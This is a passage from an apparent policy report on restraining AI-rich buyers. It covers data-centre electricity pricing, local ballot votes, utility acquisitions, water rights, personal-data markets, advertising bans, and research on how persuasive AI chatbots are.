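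Bowring therefore wants data centres to arrange their own generation, with a separate auction and 15-year contracts for those that can't. In the example, the data centre would pay $100 for the fourth plant while everyone else went on paying $60. The rule protects other customers only if the supply is new. If the data centre instead made a private deal with the $20 plant, the existing customers would need the next three plants, and the price would reach $100 again.

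It can also favour the richest buyers. The newsletter Electron Economics argues that companies with the strongest balance sheets will sign private contracts for new plants and leave everyone else to pay for the rest. That would be a real problem if turbines stay scarce, because a utility could find that AI companies had already reserved the next five years of production.

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises that their data centres cause. Bowring says they can't keep that pledge under PJM's current rules, and changing the rules has proved difficult. Last summer PJM proposed that the largest new users bring new capacity, have a special "backstop" auction buy it, or accept cuts when power is short (Data Center Frontier, *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved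 only part of the auction plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October, FERC rejected most of the plan for cuts, saying it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

In a letter quoted by the American Public Power Association, PJM's board says the states must act because it has no power to charge individual data centres for retail costs. The shortage has become less certain. Utilities have cut their forecasts of large new demand, and the backstop purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). As of late 2026, data centres and households in PJM still share one capacity price.

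Priority rules are simpler. A 2025 Texas law makes new users of 75 MW or more install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. FERC has also created a cheaper, interruptible service for data centres beside power plants in PJM. The grid doesn't have to serve them when it lacks spare capacity, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*. Such rules help to keep the power on in homes but do little to limit household electricity bills.

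### What voters decided in November 2026

Voters who can't stop AI companies from outbidding them can still block new data centres. On November 3, they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. The measures included bans and temporary moratoriums (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Residents of Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, also removed the mayor and two commissioners who had supported it.

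The opposition goes well beyond those towns. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Texas also has a sales-tax exemption for data centres, at a projected cost of $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Ending such a subsidy would be a milder step than a ban.

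A local ban protects a town's land and water better than its electricity bills, because if the developer moves to the next county, both places still buy capacity in the same auction. Developers may also move to the towns that most need the tax revenue, which are the least able to refuse. But the votes show that residents could block some of the world's richest companies when the power to do so had not been sold.

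### When the buyer wants the power company

Some AI companies and their financiers are also buying electricity suppliers. In December 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to pay $4.75 billion plus debt for Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centres. The same month, a BlackRock-owned investment firm and a Canadian pension investor completed a $6.2 billion purchase of Allete, a utility that serves northern Minnesota. BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia are part of a group that agreed to buy a large data-centre company. Blackstone, which owns another large data-centre company, agreed in 2025 to buy the parent of New Mexico's largest electric utility.

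Buying a developer of new power plants is close to bringing your own supply. Buying a utility is more worrying, because households can't switch to another set of wires. State regulators approve a utility's prices, so a new owner can't simply double them. But it might build lines mainly for its own data centres and ask all customers to pay for them. The regulator would know much less than the owner about which lines the grid needed. A judge who reviewed the Allete sale recommended rejecting it, but Minnesota's regulator approved it after the buyers offered concessions on prices and investment.

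Owning power plants can be dangerous even without a monopoly. In the earlier example with the data centre connected, the grid needs four of the five plants and the price is $100. Someone who owns the $20 and $60 plants earns $20,000 a day. If they withdraw the $20 plant, the grid has to use the $300 plant, and they earn $30,000 from the $60 plant alone. The total bill triples from $40,000 to $120,000.

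PJM requires most power plants to take part in its auctions and caps the offers of owners who could otherwise manipulate the price. To identify them, it checks whether the grid could meet demand without a given supplier and the two largest others. The market has failed that test in nearly every auction since 2007, so the caps matter a great deal. They also apply to every such owner, whoever it is, so they are a good model for restraining an AI-rich buyer.

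### Screening buyers and keeping a veto

In 2016, the Australian state of New South Wales offered investors a 99-year lease of 50.4% of Ausgrid, the electricity network in and around Sydney. The final bidders were a Chinese state-owned company and a Hong Kong company. Australia's treasurer blocked both on national security grounds. Two Australian investment funds then took the lease in a deal worth about A$16 billion.

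The screening worked as intended, but private owners still gained control of the network for a century. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers domestic buyers as well as foreign ones. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company doing specified work in 17 sensitive areas, including energy and data infrastructure, needs the government's approval first. Ministers can block a purchase only to protect national security, so they may be unable to stop a buyer who would raise bills or neglect repairs.

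A golden share lets a sale go ahead but gives the government a veto over particular decisions afterwards. President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025. President Trump allowed the purchase that June in return for a golden share, which carries no dividends. Without the government's consent, US Steel may not:

- cut or delay $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised by 2028
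- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- move its legal home, production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle certain plants for set periods
- buy competing American businesses

The government may also appoint one director. Trump or someone he names holds the veto while he is president, and afterwards it passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration reportedly threatened to use the veto that came with its golden share. But an AI-rich buyer that owned a utility under a similar arrangement would need to win over only one politician to avoid a veto. A better version would give the veto to a board whose members serve fixed terms, and require the board to publish its reasons. Governments in the European Union have less freedom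 to try this because the EU's top court has struck down several golden shares for restricting investment, including Britain's in the airport operator BAA in 2003.

### What Chicago can no longer do cheaply

In December 2008, Chicago's council approved a 75-year lease of about 36,000 parking meters within days of seeing the proposal. A company led by the bank Morgan Stanley paid $1.15 billion. The city was short of money and spent most of the payment within a few years. Its inspector general estimated that keeping the meters would have been worth about $974 million more than the city received. At a 5% return, a 75-year lease transfers 97% of an asset's value, by the formula in the discussion of land.

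Drivers noticed the higher prices first. The rate at the cheapest meters rose from 25 cents an hour to $1 in 2009 and $2 by 2013. By 2022, the investors had collected more than they had paid, with over 60 years left in the deal.

Chicago also lost some of its freedom to decide how to use its streets. It can still remove parking spaces for a bus lane or close a road for a festival, but beyond certain allowances it must pay the company for the lost revenue. The same applies if it cuts prices or hours. The city accepted limits on opening public car parks that would compete with the meters. Voters can elect a new council, but the contract binds every council for about 18 mayoral terms.

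If Edgewater had signed a contract like this with a data-centre developer, its voters could still have passed their ban, but Edgewater might have had to compensate the developer for decades of lost profits.

### Tradable water rights in Chile

Chile's 1981 water code separated water rights from land. The state gave the rights to applicants free and permanently, and holders could sell them but never had to use the water. In the Limarí valley, where reservoirs and canals make it easy to move water, the market helped farmers trade during droughts. This is a benefit because a farmer with young fruit trees may need the water far more than a neighbour growing potatoes.

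Elsewhere, companies held large water rights they didn't use, and a few power companies acquired most of the rights suitable for hydroelectric dams. In the avocado-growing province of Petorca, some villages came to rely on water from tanker trucks while large orchards still had irrigation. A long drought and illegal pumping contributed to the shortage, along with the trade in rights.

Chile began charging for unused water rights in 2005. A larger reform in 2022 gave priority to drinking water and sanitation, limited new rights to renewable 30-year terms, and let the state cancel rights left unused for long enough. But the time limit didn't apply to older rights, and the state had already given away rights to most of the water in the driest regions. A country that wants time limits on water rights should set them before it hands out the rights, because it may have to pay to take the rights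 back later, as France had to do with its judgeships.

### Whether computing belongs on the list

If businesses, hospitals and governments come to depend on AI as they depend on electricity, whoever controls computing could have similar power. How worrying this is depends partly on the number of suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the squares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US authorities treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

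| Part of the supply chain | Index | Number of equal suppliers with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1 |

Cloud computing doesn't yet need the protection that a town's only water supply does, because customers can still switch companies, though switching may be slow and expensive. But a buyer who controlled the only maker of the chip-printing machines could decide who produces advanced chips. Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing access to such an input, not paying more for it, since it makes up only a small part of the final product's cost. A price cap wouldn't prevent that loss of access. Governments should screen any change of control over companies that make such inputs,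 including purchases by domestic buyers, and could require these companies to supply all lawful customers on similar terms.

The index counts suppliers but does not measure who has reserved their output. If one AI company booked most of the world's new chips for five years, the scores in the table could stay the same. Commitments on the scale of Anthropic's $900.9 billion are a reason to monitor such reservations. A limit on the share of scarce capacity that any one customer can reserve would address this problem more directly than a limit on owning data centres.

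### Which rule is enough

A priority rule is enough when the danger is a short emergency, such as a freezing night or a dry summer. It can guarantee homes and hospitals a minimum, and officials don't have to judge anyone's wealth or motives. A price rule is better for dealing with high bills during the rest of the year, provided officials can tell which costs the large customer causes and somebody can build more supply. Where the water supply is fixed, an AI-rich buyer can pay the full cost and still take the water, so people need a guaranteed share all year.

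A veto suits a few large, visible decisions, like closing a plant or selling a utility. It can't make an owner replace old pipes or send out repair crews after a storm, so a regulator also has to set prices and standards.

The case for public ownership is strongest where people depend on a single network and the everyday decisions about running it are too important to leave to a contract. Public ownership doesn't guarantee good decisions. Flint, Michigan, had a public water system in 2014 when officials changed the source of its water to save money and exposed residents to lead. Public ownership also doesn't prevent a sale. Chicago's council approved its deal in less than a week. A city could require a referendum before it sells a network or leases it for more than, say, ten years, and give residents several months to read the terms before they vote.

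## Personal data

Unlike land, votes and water companies, personal data can be sold without the seller giving it up. A woman who sells her medical records still has them, and the buyer can resell copies to a hundred others.

A buyer can also use people's records to learn about others who never sold theirs. Suppose 600 households in the water town sell the firm their bank records. The firm can work out how debt correlates with things anyone can see, such as the age of a family's car, and then estimate the debts of the other 400 households. It could use those estimates to predict which families would sell their shares for the least money, or to choose which advertisement to show them.

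### How one sale lowers the price of the next

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a buyer who wants to predict what people are like. Each person's data gives imprecise information about that person and about anyone similar. The buyer offers each person a take-it-or-leave-it price, in cash or as a free service.

Take identical twins whose health has a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. Each puts a value of $150 on keeping the buyer from learning everything about her health, and proportionately less on keeping back part of it. Learning everything about one twin is worth only $100 to the buyer, so neither twin ought to sell. They may both sell anyway:

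1. If the first twin sells alone, her data removes 50% of the buyer's uncertainty about her. She loses $75 of privacy, so she wants at least $75. The same data removes 40.5% of the uncertainty about her sister, who loses about $61 and gets nothing.
2. The sister now has less to protect. Selling her own data would raise what the buyer knows about her from 40.5% to 62.7%. That costs her only another $33, so she will accept $33.
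3. Her sale exposes the first twin in the same way, so the buyer can offer each of them $33.

If *v* is the value each twin puts on complete privacy and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation, the price for each when both sell is:

*price = v × (2 − ρ²)² ÷ (2 × (4 − ρ²))*

With no correlation, the price would be half of *v*, or $75. Once the correlation passes about 0.85, the buyer pays less for both twins' data than it would pay for one twin's alone. In the example, the buyer pays $67 for information worth $125 to it, while each twin gives up privacy worth $94 and receives $33. The trade leaves the buyer and the twins $63 worse off in total.

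The twins could both refuse, and neither would then want to sell alone for $33, because that would cost her $75. In the model, when both outcomes are stable, the buyer can steer people to the one it prefers. That assumption is plausible for millions of strangers, but less so for twins. The trap resembles the takeover in which households sold shares worth $10,000 for $6,000, except that this buyer doesn't have to threaten anyone.

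In this model, the price of personal data reflects only how much privacy a person has left to protect after others have sold their data. A low price therefore doesn't support the claim, sometimes made by companies, that people don't care much about privacy.

### When to ban or tax data sales

If each twin valued complete privacy at only $50, the same sale would create $63 of value instead of destroying it, and a ban would prevent that gain. Some real sales do create value. For example, someone who doesn't mind sharing a scan may help researchers detect a disease earlier.

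Most markets include some people who value their privacy less than the buyer values their information, and others who value it more. In the model, the first group always sells, so the second loses some privacy whatever it decides. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a ban raises total welfare if this loss is larger than the most that anyone could gain from data about the first group. In one example, ten people value their privacy at 90% of what the information is worth to the buyer, and ten others value theirs more highly. Because the gains from trade are so small, even a fairly weak correlation between the groups can make the market harmful. Competition between buyers doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

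A tax can be more selective than a ban. A $35 tax on each sale would make the harmful purchase from the first twins unprofitable but still allow the sale by the $50 twins. But it would also stop a sale by a woman who values her privacy at $50 and resembles nobody else. She would accept $25 for data worth $50 to the buyer, and the buyer's $25 profit wouldn't cover the tax. A different tax for each person would avoid this, but the tax office would have to know how much everyone values privacy and whose data reveals information about whom.

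The model also adds the buyer's profit to everyone else's welfare, so a very rich buyer's gain can outweigh the sellers' losses. If an AI company could make $1,000 from complete information about each of the first twins, the trade would count as efficient. Each twin would still get $33 and end up $61 worse off, because the price depends on how much they value privacy and how alike they are, not on what the buyer can afford. A legislator worried about disempowerment therefore has reason to restrict some sales that are efficient under the model.

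### Four rules and their gaps

| Rule | What it forbids | Who can enforce it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2008 | Selling or otherwise profiting from fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers | Anyone affected | Using the data to improve a company's own products |
| Maryland, 2025 | Selling sensitive data | The attorney general | Transfers that the customer directs, and mergers |
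| US Justice Department, 2025 | Selling large sets of sensitive data to buyers linked to six countries | The federal government | Sales to American buyers |
| Brazil, 2025 | Payments by one company for iris scans | The data protection authority | Unpaid scans, and other companies |

Illinois banned the sale of fingerprints, even with the customer's consent, after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay by fingerprint and might have sold their prints along with its other assets. People can sue under the law for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about face recognition in photographs. But that case, like most of the others, was about collecting data without permission, so the large settlements are better evidence for the law's consent rules than for its ban on sales.

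The ban mattered more to Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police and companies a tool for identifying the people in them. In 2022 it agreed to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database. In 2025 a court approved a separate settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, so they now gain if the company sells more access to their photographs.

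In a 2021 case against Microsoft, a federal court read the Illinois ban as covering deals that give others access to biometric data, so a company that uses face scans to improve its own software doesn't break the rule just by selling the software. An AI company may therefore be able to license a model trained on the scans as long as it doesn't give others access to them.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) covers much more, including genetic data, precise location, and data that reveals a person's health or religion. The Act doesn't count a transfer as a sale if the customer "directs" the company to make it. The Act's definition of consent rules out broad terms of use and deceptive screens, but the exception for directed transfers doesn't mention consent, so a company might try to get the instruction with a quick click. A business may also give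 data to a contractor to process on its behalf, so an AI company could handle a fitness app's records without buying them, though only for the app's purposes.

A July 2026 amendment extended the sales ban to sensitive facts that a company infers, according to Inside Privacy's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round-Up* (2026). A shop that infers from a customer's purchases that she has diabetes can't sell that conclusion, but it may still be able to sell the list of purchases, from which the buyer could infer the same thing.

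Maryland's fines are high enough to worry most companies. The maximum is $10,000 for a first violation, so if a court treated the sale of 10,000 people's records as 10,000 violations, the total could reach $100 million. But offenders are hard to catch, because people rarely find out that a company has sold their data. Those who do find out can't sue under the Act. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025) says that the office had one lawyer with the necessary expertise, no technologists and no extra money for the new law. The office expected to carry out few or no investigations on its own initiative. Connecticut, a smaller state, had six lawyers and a technical expert for the same kind of work.

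The Act also started slowly. It took effect in October 2025 but didn't apply to companies' handling of data until April 2026, and until April 2027 the attorney general must consider giving offenders 60 days to correct a violation (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland’s Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*). In August 2026 a coalition of civil rights groups filed a complaint alleging that several companies were illegally selling location data or supplying data to immigration authorities. Two of them, Penlink and Thomson Reuters, told NPR that they complied with the law, and the attorney general's office declined to comment (Joffe-Block, 2026, *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*). The office says a bill in Congress would replace the state's rules with weaker ones (Maryland Office of the Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney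 General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections*).

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred American companies from selling large sets of sensitive data to buyers in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to firms at least half owned by such buyers. A set counts as large if it covers more than 100 people's genomes, 1,000 people's fingerprints or 10,000 people's health records. The ban also applies to licensing access to the data, and to data with the names removed. Sellers must get any other foreign buyer to promise not to resell the data to those countries, but may struggle to check whether the buyer keeps that promise. A buyer could also split a purchase among several firms to stay under the thresholds. That would break the rule's ban on evasion, but investigators would have to find out who was behind the firms.

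The department put off most civil enforcement until July 2025 for companies that were trying to comply. The maximum civil fine is about $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A broker that sold data for $10 million and had a one-in-five chance of getting caught would face an expected fine of only $4 million, though wilful offenders also risk prison. The rule does not stop an American AI company from buying the same data.

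### Why Brazil stopped payments for iris scans

Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises so that they can later prove online that they are human. It paid Brazilians in cryptocurrency for their scans until January 2025, when Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop all forms of payment. The order is strictly a market ban, because Brazilians may still provide scans for free.

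Brazilian law requires consent to be freely given, and the authority reasoned that money could influence people's decisions, especially if they are vulnerable, according to Biometric Update's *Brazil bans TFH from offering compensation for biometric data*. This reasoning is closer to Satz's concern about desperate sellers than to the twins' problem. An iris scan reveals little about anyone else, since even identical twins have different irises. But people can't change their irises if their scans are leaked or stolen, so the harm may be permanent.

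An appeal suspended the order for about two weeks, and the company kept paying during that time. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) describes a scan from that period that took seconds and was credited immediately. After the authority restored the ban, the company proposed a different legal basis for handling the data so it could resume payments, as Digital Policy Alert's *Tools for Humanity appealed ruling upholding suspension of financial compensation grants* reports. The authority refused to relax the ban and added a daily fine for breaches, according to ANPD's *Voto 11*. The authority upheld the order again in August 2025.

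The ban was relatively easy to supervise because the company was paying members of the public in shops. Sales by brokers would be harder to supervise, because a broker can sell a million records to one buyer without a shop and possibly without witnesses.

### Buying the company that holds the data

Maryland's Act doesn't count a transfer of data in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy as a sale. Illinois has no such exception, but a buyer of all a company's shares hardly needs one, because the company itself still holds any fingerprints it collected.

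The genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. More than two dozen states went to court to prevent a sale of the data without each customer's consent. A nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million, or about $20 a customer, and promised to honour the company's privacy policy. A drug company had bid $256 million. An AI-rich buyer could easily have outbid both, and would then also have learned something about millions of the customers' relatives who had never taken a test.

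Governments could review purchases of companies that hold personal data, as they review purchases of power companies, and judge them by what the data reveals rather than by the price. They could also require the new owner to delete the data of any customer who doesn't agree to the transfer. The data of customers who do agree would still give the owner information about those customers' relatives.

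### Selling data as a group

The twins would do much better if they had to sell together. If each valued complete privacy at $150, they would need at least $188 between them, but the buyer would pay at most $125, so there would be no sale. If each valued it at $50, they could settle on a price between $31 and $63 each, while bargaining separately would bring them only $11. A group can therefore refuse harmful sales and get a better price for useful ones, which neither a ban nor a tax does.

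*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes collective bargaining for journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users. It argues that because information is easy to copy, competition pushes its price towards the cost of making one more copy, which is close to zero. People who produce information then earn little from it, while the companies with the most capital can do the most with it. AI widens this gap by making it much easier to extract value from public information.

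Vincent and colleagues propose that trusted organisations pool many people's information and negotiate over pay, permitted uses and reporting. They want US regulators to declare such bargaining legal, because sellers who set prices together may break antitrust law. They also call for better ways to measure how much a dataset contributes to a model, since a group that doesn't know what its data is worth can't judge an offer.

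Collective action over personal data could turn into an unhealthy cartel. High prices would especially hurt universities and small AI firms, and might mean that only the richest companies could pay. The group also has to include most of the people with similar data. If one twin joins and the other sells her data on her own, the group has much less left to protect.

A more serious objection is that a bargaining body gives an AI-rich buyer a single target to bribe. Suppose 5 million people would each sell their records for $20, but a union demands $60. If the buyer gives five of the union's nine directors $5 million each to accept $20, it spends $25 million and saves $200 million on the records. It could disguise the bribes as well-paid jobs a year later. Vincent and colleagues rely on representatives with broader aims than money or power, but such people may be hard to identify in advance,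 and a buyer may offer more than they can resist.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a mediator that would remove from each seller's data whatever it reveals about people who refuse to sell. This remedy has the same difficulty, because the mediator needs everyone's data, including that of the people who refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that the scheme works only if the mediator is completely trustworthy.

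Several unions would be harder to buy than one, but the buyer could play them off against each other. Two unions with similar members are in the same position as the twins, because once one sells, the other has less to protect. A single union whose members must approve each large deal by secret ballot seems safer, particularly if its directors can't work for a buyer for several years afterwards. Members would still need independent advice, or they might approve whatever the directors recommended.

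### Companies that don't need to buy

A ban on selling data does little to restrain a company that gathers it from its own users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages when they ask for help, and no sale takes place. A ban may even increase the lead of the largest AI companies. A start-up that needs 50,000 medical histories has to get them from someone else, while a company with hundreds of millions of users can collect them itself.

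Maryland goes further than a sales ban by limiting collection. The Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland* explains that a business may collect or use sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product the customer has asked for. That should stop a torch app from recording where people go. The rule limits an AI assistant less, because the assistant can do almost any task better if it knows more about the user. The company could describe its product as an assistant that knows you, and then argue that nearly all data about you is necessary. Customers can opt out of targeted advertising, but Maryland's law doesn't count ads based on what people do on a company's own sites as targeted.

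Limits on use can cover data that a company collects itself. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest letting each person decide whether a company may use other people's data to choose that person's advertisements and services. This would protect someone who had told a chatbot nothing but whose friends had confided in it a great deal.

In the water town, the firm might run the AI assistant that 600 households use to manage their money. It could then estimate the debts of the other 400 without buying any records, so a ban on selling data would not apply. A rule against using personal data to decide what to offer each household for its share would cover this, but only if a regulator could inspect how the firm set its offers.

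## Attention and the media

Knowing which families are in debt helps the firm in the water town only if it can get them to listen. It can buy their attention in three ways. It can pay for reach, such as a page in the local newspaper, which people may skip. It can pay for placement, so that a website lists its offer first or an AI assistant recommends it when a family asks whether to sell. Or it can buy the newspaper, the website or the assistant and decide what people see.

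Buying attention can also shut other people out. If the local radio station has 20 advertising slots a day at $50 each, the firm could buy all of them for $1,000 a day until the vote. Opponents could still print leaflets, but residents have limited time to read them.

### What advertising bans have done

Tobacco provides the most evidence on advertising bans. The BMJ Group summarises a 2025 review that pooled 16 studies of about half a million people. With bans in place, the odds of smoking were 20% lower and the risk of taking it up was 37% lower. If 25% of people would smoke without a ban, 20% lower odds would mean about 21% smoke with one. The review found no link between bans and quitting.

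Most of these studies were observational, and governments that ban tobacco advertising often raise tobacco taxes too, so effects attributed to the bans may be due to other policies. *Overview of systematic reviews on the health-related effects of government tobacco control* reports that four earlier reviews found no clear fall in smoking. Akter, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions*, drew on 476 studies and found that anti-smoking campaigns, health warnings and tax increases did most to help people quit.

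Gaps in the bans may explain part of the disagreement, since a company that can't advertise on television can sponsor a football team instead. *The impact of tobacco control policies on smoking initiation* describes a study of 22 mostly rich countries from 1970 to 1992. In it, Saffer and Chaloupka found that comprehensive bans greatly reduced cigarette consumption while partial bans did little. But Blecher later found that both kinds worked in a sample of 52 countries.

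Quebec has banned advertising aimed at children under 13 since 1980. French-speaking families there mostly watched Quebec's own channels, while English-speaking families also watched channels from Ontario and the United States, which the ban didn't reach. In *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children*, Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis (2011) used this difference to estimate the ban's effect, comparing households in Quebec and Ontario between 1984 and 1992 by language and by whether they had children. The ban made affected families 13% less likely to buy fast food in a given week, though families that did buy it spent as much as before. Dhar and Baylis estimate that it cut fast-food spending by $88 million a year, and warn that such bans need media markets that don't overlap. Few markets are as separate now that children watch videos online.

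São Paulo's Clean City Law of 2007 banned billboards and limited shop signs across the city. Advertisers told Time that they had taken down 15,000 billboards. According to the City of New York, more than 70% of residents approved of the law, and it cost São Paulo almost nothing because businesses had to remove their own signs or risk a heavy fine. Inspectors could enforce it easily because billboards are in plain view. We can't tell from the law's popularity whether residents bought less or simply saw the same brands on television.

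São Paulo's ban on outdoor advertising has also weakened. Circle Economy's *Banning billboards and outdoor advertising in São Paulo to reduce consumption* says the city began allowing some advertising again after five years. A proposal to soften the law passed a first council vote in 2025, and Emerging Europe's *Out of sight* describes plans, supported by the mayor, to wrap four buildings at a central junction in LED panels.

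### Political advertising in Britain and the EU

Britain forbids paid political advertising on television and radio year-round, not just before elections. Parties get free broadcasts instead, and broadcasters must by law be impartial. The ban also stopped the campaign group Animal Defenders International from showing an advertisement in which a girl played a primate in a cage (O Fathaigh, 2013).

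In April 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The British government had argued that selling airtime would turn democratic influence into a commodity. It also thought a cap on each group's spending would fail, because a rich buyer could spread its money among allied groups or create new ones.

The majority asked whether Parliament had good general reasons for a blanket rule and had considered them carefully, not whether a milder rule would have been enough. The better those reasons were, the less weight it gave to the effect on one campaign group. Voorhoof (2013), in *European Court of Human Rights*, calls the judgment controversial, and Lewis thinks it raises serious problems for how courts decide free speech cases. The ban treats some opponents unequally, since a zoo may advertise tickets on television but a group that objects to zoos can't buy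 a slot to reply.

The EU chose to require disclosure rather than ban political advertisements. Since October 10, 2025, each advertisement has had to carry a label and show who paid, how much, and which election or law it concerns. Online advertisers may target people only with data that those people gave them and expressly agreed to let them use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive details such as religion or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to 6% of their annual turnover.

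Google and Meta responded by refusing all political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable or too uncertain. Meta also refuses ads on social issues there, so a housing charity can't pay to promote its campaign on Facebook. Two American companies closed the largest platforms to political advertisers in 27 countries, though no European legislature had voted for that. A government that relies on a few private companies to sell political reach runs the risk that they will stop selling it.

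### Whether a ban protects those already in power

Cheap online advertising probably matters most to unknown challengers, who may have to pay for the attention that sitting ministers get free on the news. *Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues, 2021) found that a wider range of American candidates advertised on Facebook than on television. Google's and Meta's withdrawal from political advertising in Europe may therefore have helped established parties.

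The history of spending caps, covered earlier, suggests the opposite, since looser caps in Britain helped sitting members. The two findings are compatible because a cap on total spending mainly restrains the candidate with the most money, while a ban on one cheap medium takes a tool away from candidates who can't afford other media.

Established companies can also benefit from a ban. From 1967, American broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages. When Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, most of the anti-smoking messages disappeared too. Cigarette consumption per person, which had been falling, rose for a few years. The tobacco companies also saved the money they had been spending to compete with each other.

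### What happened when political ads disappeared from feeds

The free-speech objection to an advertising ban is stronger if the ads do little harm. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) replaced political ads with ordinary ads in the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. The Facebook part of the experiment covered 36,906 people. Removing the political ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, donations or turnout.

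That doesn't rule out a small effect. According to the Cato Institute, an extra $1,000 of spending for one party yielded at most 30 net votes, counting both new voters and people who switched. Earlier research estimated that television spending yielded about 6 votes per $1,000. At 30 votes per $1,000, $1 million would erase a 30,000-vote lead, and that is a small sum for an AI-rich buyer. But 30 is the upper limit, and the true figure may be near zero.

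The experiment removed both parties' ads at once, so it could have missed effects that cancelled each other out. Its results are weaker evidence about a buyer whose opponents can't afford to reply. The firm in the water town would be in that position if it had bought every radio slot.

### How AI persuasion compares with advertising

A chatbot can answer each objection a person raises, while an advertisement gets only a few seconds and can't respond. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments, with 19,145 participants, in which leading AI models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

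AI can also beat the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had weeks to prepare. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

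AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded people more, but participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both worked about equally well.

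After 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A buyer would have to keep talking to people for the change to last, or talk to them shortly before they voted.

To be persuaded by a chatbot, people also have to talk to it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that, including the cost of getting voters' attention, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. They also estimated that ordinary campaigning was easier to expand.

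Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a chatbot could do without asking for a political conversation. They randomly gave 3,160 people one of three things:

- a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation that openly tried to persuade them

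Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to argue about politics.

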